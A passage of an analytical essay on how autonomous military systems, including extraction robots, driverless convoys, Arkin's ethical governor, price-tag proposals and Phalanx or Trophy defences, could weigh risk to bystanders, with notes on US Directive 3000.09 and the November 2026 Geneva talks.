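The strongest reason to save the cargo may be the danger it poses to the shoppers. If a truckload of shells is about to catch fire in the market, moving it endangers the shoppers but also protects them. The software should compare the risk to them from moving the truck with the risk from leaving it there, and give no weight to the value of the shells.

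### Robots that evacuate the wounded

Retter defends a right of self-defence for extraction robots, unmanned machines that carry wounded soldiers off the battlefield. One example is the Battlefield Extraction-Assist Robot (BEAR), which a human operator controls, though there are plans to give it more autonomy. The law of war forbids attacks on military medical staff and their patients, but it lets medics carry small arms because some enemies attack them anyway. Retter thinks robots doing the same work should have small arms too.

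She accepts that a robot has no interest in its own survival, so the usual reason for self-defence does not apply to it. She argues instead that a disabled robot cannot rescue anyone else. The First Geneva Convention protects medical transports even when they are empty, which suggests that the law protects future care as well as the patients already aboard.

This is a good reason to protect the robot, but its strength depends on how soon a replacement would arrive. Suppose a robot rescues two people a day and each rescue averts a risk of 0.1. If the army needs five days to replace the robot, saving it averts a total risk of 1.0. If a spare is waiting at the field hospital, saving it may avert almost none. Retter gives no figures for this, and a robot under fire may have no information about whether a spare exists.

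Her case for defending patients is simpler because somebody's life is at stake now. The convention requires armies to protect the wounded as well as to refrain from attacking them, and a patient may be unable to protect himself.

Retter would let the robot use force only when it is highly certain that an attack is unlawful. It should first try to communicate, then try non-lethal means, and use lethal force only as a last resort. It could wait until someone fires, or place itself between the patient and the gun. The duty to treat all the wounded equally means it might have to defend an enemy patient against its own side, which armies may dislike.

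These limits mostly guard against misjudging the person who approaches. They protect bystanders less, since a robot may identify a gunman correctly and still hit a shopper behind him. In a market, shielding the patient and withdrawing slowly would usually satisfy the necessity requirement better than shooting.

The medical exception is also narrower than ordinary self-defence. According to Retter, medics may not use force to resist capture or to stop an enemy from checking that they are doing medical work. A robot that treated every armed person in its path as an attacker could break these rules and lose its legal protection, leaving its patients worse off than if it had been unarmed.

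The distinction should affect driving as well. If the gunmen are shooting at two wounded soldiers, creeping out through the shoppers averts a risk of 0.20 and imposes one of 0.05. If they only want to capture the vehicle and would treat the patients properly, escaping averts little medical harm and is much harder to justify. The robot may be unable to distinguish an attempt to kill from an attempt to capture. Retter notes that poor visibility can confuse its cameras and that noise can distort speech, so it could mistake a demand to stop for a threat to kill.

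Someone must also answer for the robot's mistakes. Retter suggests commanders, designers, manufacturers or politicians, depending on what went wrong. She thinks the army should not deploy the robot if nobody will accept responsibility in advance. The same condition would be sensible for an unarmed truck that may drive through people.

### Convoys ordered not to stop

American veterans of the Iraq war have described orders not to stop supply convoys for people in the road. The orders were meant to prevent insurgents from using a person to halt a convoy and then attacking it. A convoy that followed them would hit anyone who couldn't get out of the way, though the accounts are better evidence that such orders existed than of how many people they killed.

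The order to keep moving is the reverse of Waymo's practice of staying still. Both rules depend on where a person is and very little on whether an attack is under way. As a result, an American convoy could run over a child when there was no ambush, and a robotaxi could stay stopped during an assault.

Most people who step into a road are not trying to stop a convoy for an ambush, so a blanket order to drive on puts an extreme weight on soldiers' safety. Suppose one person in a hundred is, and an ambush would impose a total risk of 1.20 on four soldiers. Driving on then averts an expected risk of 0.012 but imposes a risk of perhaps 0.90 on the person in the road. The order makes sense only if a soldier's risk counts at least 75 times as much as the other person's. Even if an ambush were certain, driving on would avert only about 1.3 times as much risk as it imposed.

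An order never to stop gives insurgents who know of it less reason to send people into the road. But, as with robotaxis, it cannot deter people who are in the road by accident. It also may not deter insurgents who do not care about the people they send, and the sight of a convoy running someone over could help them recruit.

Removing the driver removes the main reason for the order, at least for a truck travelling alone. In a mixed convoy, an empty truck that stops may trap the soldiers behind it, so its escape can still avert risk to people even though nobody is aboard. The army can reduce this risk beforehand by leaving wider gaps between vehicles, putting crewed trucks in front, or programming an empty truck to pull aside before it stops.

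Some driverless convoys use a leader-follower arrangement, in which unmanned trucks follow the path of a crewed one. In a market, the lead driver may find a gap and pass through it safely, after which people step back into the road. A truck that copies the path exactly would hit them. Each follower therefore needs to check the road for itself and be able to stop, even if the lead driver orders it to keep going.

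## Weapons that apply proportionality by calculation or by preset limits

Some military machines respond to danger by firing instead of evading it. They matter here because they are the main attempts to apply military proportionality at machine speed, which a driverless truck in an ambush would also have to do. Engineers have tried two methods. The weapon can estimate the civilian harm before each attack and compare it with a permitted level, or people can decide beforehand where, when and at what it may fire, so it only has to detect a threat and shoot.

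### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who argues that robots could behave better in war than soldiers, developed the best-known example of the first method. In 2009 he and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described a prototype "ethical governor", funded by the US Army. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits.

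The governor sits between the software that selects the robot's actions and the controllers that move it and fire its weapons. Every lethal action must pass through the governor. It cannot propose an attack, but it can block one or change how the robot carries it out. When it blocks an attack, it sends the reason to the planning software, which can look for another plan, and it alerts the operator.

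It checks a proposed attack in five steps:

1. The robot's sensors classify people and objects and attach a certainty to each classification. Someone has set the required certainty before the mission.
2. The governor converts this information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
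3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. If the attack would break any of them, the governor blocks it.
4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it also blocks the attack.
5. If the attack passes both tests, a proportionality routine searches for an acceptable way to carry it out.

The prohibitions are hard constraints. The robot stores those based on the laws of war in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. It stores the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory. The fourth step makes the robot more restrained than the law requires, since the lawfulness of an attack is not enough to permit it to fire.

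### The search for a proportionate attack

The proportionality routine starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage for the rest, and keeps the position that would cause the least. It then checks the result against a table.

The table rates the military necessity of destroying the target from 1 to 5. At level 1, the robot must not cause any collateral damage. It may cause low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage only at level 5. If attacking from the best position would cause more damage than the limit allows, the routine tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets the limit, the robot does not attack.

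This is a cap on harm that rises with the importance of the target. The researchers invented the figures for the prototype's weapons:

| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of possible civilian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.3 m |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 6 m |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 610 m |

The routine selects the first weapon that stays within the limit, so it can select the bomb even when a missile would hurt no civilians. The necessity requirement would allow this only if the missile were much less likely to work, as it is here. But the simulated drone carried four missiles. If effectiveness means the chance of success, and each missile's chance is independent, firing all four would have a 59 per cent chance of stopping the convoy. The published routine does not consider this option because it compares only single weapons and release positions.

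### Two simulated attacks

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone. They set the drone to attack every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy fighters at a funeral. They are inside a kill zone, but the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. It does so before estimating how many civilian mourners the attack might kill. If the funeral party had been a few streets from the cemetery, its safety would have depended on other rules and on that estimate.

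In the second scenario, an enemy convoy is close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The mission requires the drone to attack convoys, so the governor searches for a position from which to release the bomb. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building, then finds one that spares both but might kill the people in the taxi. The drone is allowed to attack because the limit permits a small amount of collateral damage.

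The demonstration used only simulated cases that the researchers had prepared. In these cases the drone had already identified its targets with confidence, and the researchers state that their approach assumes robots will be able to do this in a real battle. The scenarios are good evidence that the software follows its rules, but they don't show how often it would get the facts right over a real town. A circle with a radius of 610 metres covers about 1.2 square kilometres, so in a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre it would contain more than a thousand people, most of them harder to find than a taxi parked in the open.

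### Why "excessive" is hard to compute

*AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality* (Zając, 2023) divides a proportionality judgment into three parts: estimating the collateral damage, assessing the military advantage, and deciding whether the damage is excessive.

Zając thinks software can do the first part. Predicting whether a bomb will bring down the house next to a bridge is a physics problem, and armies already use programs for it. Indirect harm is harder to predict. For example, an attack that damages a power station can kill people by leaving them unable to call an ambulance. He wants armies to count these deaths, and suggests giving the weapon a database of sites like power stations, since their locations rarely change.

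The military advantage of an attack depends on context that the weapon usually lacks. Destroying one tank may achieve little unless the tank blocks the road a general plans to use for tomorrow's offensive, and a drone can't detect that plan with its cameras.

Deciding what is excessive is harder still, because the two sides of the comparison have no common unit. Zając asks whether maiming five people is better than killing one, and how many lives are worth risking to save Notre-Dame. He thinks anyone who gave an exact answer would seem insane. People can rule out extreme answers, but reasonable answers may differ by a factor of ten.

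The problem remains even when lives are at stake on both sides. Zając discusses an American captain who was under fire with two wounded men. The captain fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and child, and killed them. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks an army should weigh its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equally. On his view, the attack could be acceptable if the wounded men would otherwise have died, but not if the building had contained two mothers with two children each. Someone who thinks soldiers must accept more risk than civilians could reject even the actual attack.

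Zając objects that tables like Arkin's only move the vagueness into their labels. In the second scenario, somebody had to decide that the possible deaths of a taxi's occupants counted as "low" damage, and that decision largely settled the moral question.

The law prohibits only excessive harm, and its vagueness means that close cases are not violations. Zając doesn't think this leeway is enough to solve the problem for machines. He cites the legal philosopher Adil Haque, who argues that soldiers should refrain from any attack that is not clearly proportionate. Zając also holds that software would need human-level understanding to judge what is excessive. Better AI could help with context, for example by interpreting a battle plan, but somebody would still have to decide how much a tank is worth in civilian lives.

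### Setting a price in advance

Zając therefore asks whether people can make the judgment before the weapon leaves. He proposes three ways to do this.

A military could limit autonomous weapons to settings where they will not harm civilians, such as the sea, most air combat or a cleared desert. An uncrewed weapon could also hold its fire until the enemy shoots, as Arkin suggests for robots.

A commander could set the maximum acceptable collateral damage for a strike on a particular target. On arrival, the weapon would estimate the damage and attack only if the estimate was below the limit. Zając compares this to a pilot who carries out a strike under a general's conditions. The limit needs an expiry date because the target's military importance can change. A building at the centre of the enemy's defence may not matter in an hour, although a railway line will probably be as important tomorrow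 as it is today.

His third proposal is a "price tag" for a whole class of targets. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives it is worth risking to destroy a tank in a given sector. That number would reflect only the basic advantage of the enemy having one tank fewer. The weapon cannot determine whether a particular tank is blocking an important road, so it would count that extra advantage as zero and would not attack in some cases where a well-informed human might.

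Critics reject the idea that a factory or a radar station can be worth a set number of civilians. Zając agrees that nobody can defend a figure such as 241, but he thinks most people would accept that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is usually excessive and that killing one usually is not. If nobody could make that judgment, he argues, human commanders could not apply the proportionality rule either. He also points out that doctors and ethicists set priorities for scarce vaccines in advance instead of leaving each case to a local doctor's intuition.

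He is right that human commanders also need some sense of these limits, but the agreement he describes leaves a very wide range. An engineer has to enter a specific number between one and a hundred, and the agreement allows both five and fifty. Applying Haque's standard would move the number towards the bottom of the range.

The civilian deaths allowed by a per-target limit also add up, as the risks allowed by individual caps do in a crowd. If the limit is two civilians per tank, an army can destroy 200 tanks and kill 400 civilians without exceeding it. The army would need a second limit for the whole operation, and an instruction to choose the least harmful attack even when a more harmful one is within the per-target limit.

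A preset limit on civilian harm can also be wrong for a particular tank. Zając concedes that a weapon may fail to recognise that a crew has abandoned its tank, in which case civilians could die for almost no military advantage. He would have the commander allow for such errors beforehand, which could mean setting a lower limit on a battlefield with many wrecks.

### Utilitarian programming and self-driving cars

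In *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law* (2018), the legal scholar Elliot Winter is more optimistic about calculation. He thinks the law of war already requires a utilitarian comparison, so programmers should learn to make it properly.

He begins with self-driving cars. Mercedes-Benz proposed putting a car's occupants first, but he rejects a similar rule for weapons because they have no passengers and because the law of war requires a comparison rather than a blanket preference for one side. He finds more promise in the German ethics commission's qualified support for reducing the number of injuries. The commission left choices between lives unsettled, but he argues that a weapon's programmers cannot do so because weapons are meant to harm people.

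His argument then has four steps.

1. Machines will not judge proportionality for decades. They can only apply values that people have set.
2. Proportionality compares gain with harm, much as the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham compared pleasure with pain.
3. The comparison becomes manageable if the gain is also measured in lives saved and injuries prevented.
4. Programmers can weight each gain and harm using Bentham's criteria, which include how intense, lasting and certain it is, and how many people it affects.

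Many states count the military advantage of a whole operation, not just of a single attack. Winter accepts this but argues that they must then also count the wider harm, including long-term damage to civilians' physical and mental health.

He notes that governments already put a monetary value on life. In 2016, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.6 million. He also thinks a team working calmly before a war would set better values than a frightened soldier during one. States could publish the values, or agree to give civilian harm more weight.

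Openly published weights would be an improvement, but Winter's version of the legal test is doubtful. He requires the gain to exceed the harm, whereas the treaty prohibits only excessive harm. An attack that would save ten soldiers and kill nine civilians passes his test, although most philosophers would require a much larger benefit to justify killing nine bystanders. If the attack would kill eleven civilians, it fails his test, but the law might still permit it because the harm would only slightly exceed the gain.

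Measuring the gain in lives saved also requires a difficult estimate. Nobody knows how many people a particular tank would have killed, and the number depends on how long the war lasts. Somebody has to guess that number before the programmer can compare lives saved with lives lost. The Munich planner for cars has an easier task, because it compares injuries that might happen within the next two seconds.

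Winter's remark about passengers holds for an unmanned drone but not for a defensive weapon mounted on a tank. Such a weapon has a crew to protect, so its designers face the same question as the car maker.

### Guns that only detect and fire

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects warships from missiles and aircraft at close range. Trophy is an active protection system for tanks and other vehicles. It uses radar to detect an approaching rocket or missile, then fires a burst of small projectiles to destroy it.

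Neither has time to wait for a human decision. A rocket fired from a window 100 metres away and travelling at 200 m/s arrives in half a second. A missile that a ship detects 3 kilometres away, approaching at 300 m/s, arrives in ten seconds. That might give a sailor time to press a button, but not to get legal advice about civilian harm.

The crew therefore decides beforehand which sectors the weapon covers, whether it may fire without approval, and when to switch it on. The weapon then checks whether an object's path and speed match those of a threat. It does not estimate collateral damage or compare it with military advantage. If anyone considers proportionality, they do so when choosing the settings.

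This is much more reliable than Arkin's approach in one respect, because radar can measure a rocket's speed far better than software can assess a convoy's military value. But fragments of the interceptor or pieces of the rocket may hit people near the vehicle. An army can train the infantry who often walk beside its tanks to keep their distance, but it can't train civilians who happen to be nearby, such as shoppers in a market.

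Suppose a rocket would expose each of four soldiers in a vehicle to a risk of 0.3, for a total of 1.20. Intercepting it would remove that risk, but the fragments would expose each person nearby to a risk of 0.05. With eight people nearby, the imposed risk is 0.40, so the interception just meets a three-to-one ratio of risk averted to risk imposed. With thirty shoppers nearby, the imposed risk is 1.50, more than the risk averted. The system fires in both cases because it doesn't count the people around it.

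The comparison is fairer if it includes the risk to the shoppers from the rocket exploding against the vehicle. If that risk is 0.03 for each shopper, the interception adds only 0.02 per person, or 0.60 in total, and averts twice as much risk as it adds. The army could measure these effects on a test range and use the results to decide when crews should switch the system off, although gunmen who learned of the policy would have good reason to attack in markets.

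### The Phalanx that hit a friendly ship

The best-known Phalanx accident happened in February 1991, during the Gulf War. The frigate USS Jarrett was sailing with the battleship USS Missouri when Iraqi forces fired a missile at them. Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit Missouri, but nobody was seriously hurt.

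The target was harmless, so the burst averted no risk, and it endangered the crew of a ship the gun was not aiming at. Excluding Missouri's direction from the gun's sector would have prevented the accident. It would also have left a gap in Jarrett's defence, and the crew would have had to keep moving the gap as the two ships changed position. A better design would have the gun check what lies behind a target before firing. This check would need much less information than a proportionality calculation, since friendly ships can report where they are.

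A similar mistake in peacetime could start a war. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys recalls the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Its officers thought that American practice depth charges might be a real attack, and they considered replying with a nuclear torpedo. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to consent. Leys also quotes a warning from Paul Scharre, who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, that even a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence might fire in situations where people wished it hadn't.

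Settings that suit a war can therefore be dangerous in a crisis. A ship at war may be lost if its gun waits too long to fire, but before a war, a few seconds' delay may justify a considerable risk to the crew, because the harm from a mistaken shot includes the deaths in any war it starts. The gun's radar data doesn't show whether the country is at war, so commanders have to change the settings as the political situation changes.

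### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The US Department of Defense regulates such weapons through Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition covers both Phalanx and a drone with Arkin's governor.

The directive sets looser rules for defence against sudden attacks than for other uses. The Department of Defense's 2012 wording allowed a human-supervised weapon to select and engage targets other than people to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on manned bases and vehicles. A saturation attack uses so many weapons at once that a defender cannot deal with them individually.

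A revision in January 2023 extended the list. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that senior officials need not review several kinds of defensive system, including supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and robotic vehicles. These weapons may target only equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change made it easier to develop an armed version of Spot, a four-legged robot.

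Restricting a weapon to equipment targets keeps it from aiming at people, but it can still hit them when it fires at a rocket. This matters most for the new exemption, which removes a layer of review where there is the least reason to fire, since a drone has no crew to save. The law of war still applies, so a commander would have to consider bystanders.

The directive relies on reviews, tests and human judgment before use, and War on the Rocks points out that it doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. Its definition of failure includes software errors, jamming, decoys and unexpected situations on the battlefield. Jarrett's Phalanx fired at a decoy that its own side had launched, which suggests that tests should include friendly countermeasures too.

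The 2023 wording may soon be out of date, or may be already. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report, says a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a separate revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine envisages systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them, and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

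### What the machine must know, and who answers for errors

The methods differ mainly in how much they leave for the machine to work out during an attack.

| Method | People decide beforehand | The machine must establish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkin's governor | Prohibitions, obligations, necessity levels, damage limits | What the target is, which civilians and buildings are nearby, and what each weapon would do to them | It misses a crowded building |
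| Zając's price tag | Permitted civilian harm for a class of target, the area and the expiry date | The class of target and the likely civilian harm | It attacks an abandoned tank |
| Phalanx or Trophy | Sectors, modes and times | Whether a fast object is approaching on a threatening path | It fires at a decoy or injures people nearby |

Phalanx and Trophy need the fewest facts, so they are the easiest to test. They can be this simple only because their task is narrow. A crew can reasonably decide in advance that an incoming missile is worth shooting down, but not that every group of armed men is worth bombing.

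Responsibility is easiest to trace when a named person chose the setting that caused the harm. If a commander leaves a Trophy system on in a crowded market against orders, investigators know whom to question. If the crew followed orders but the manufacturer had understated the spread of fragments, the manufacturer or the officials who accepted its tests are at fault.

Arkin's software runs its check only after somebody has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. Someone is therefore answerable for every attack, but that person may not have helped write the prohibitions or the damage table. If the governor permits a bad attack because of an error in the table, blaming only that person would be unfair. A record of who approved each rule would help assign blame fairly, and the prototype already stores the source of each constraint.

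When a weapon uses a price tag, the commander who sets it is the obvious person to answer for it. Zając compares an army that loses contact with its weapon to one that cannot reach a pilot with new orders. The comparison works if the commander could not have foreseen the delay. It is weaker if the commander sent the weapon into an area with known jamming and gave its instructions a late expiry date, because the commander could have foreseen that the instructions might go out of date.

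Supervision can make responsibility less clear. A soldier who has half a second to stop Trophy from firing cannot meaningfully approve the shot, so it would be wrong to treat that soldier as the decision-maker. *War on the Rocks* argues that talk of a human "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, and that accountability should rest on the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* summarises the directive as requiring everyone who authorises, directs or operates such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

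### The Geneva talks in November 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, a review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years on the subject.

According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

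The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to them. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations at once. Campaigners called the result watered down.

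The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would probably keep Phalanx and Trophy legal but limit where and when armies could use them. A drone that attacked a gathering of soldiers would be illegal, even if Arkin's governor had approved the attack. Zając's tank hunter is harder to classify because it targets a vehicle but will usually kill the crew. The experts would have to decide whether that counts as targeting people.
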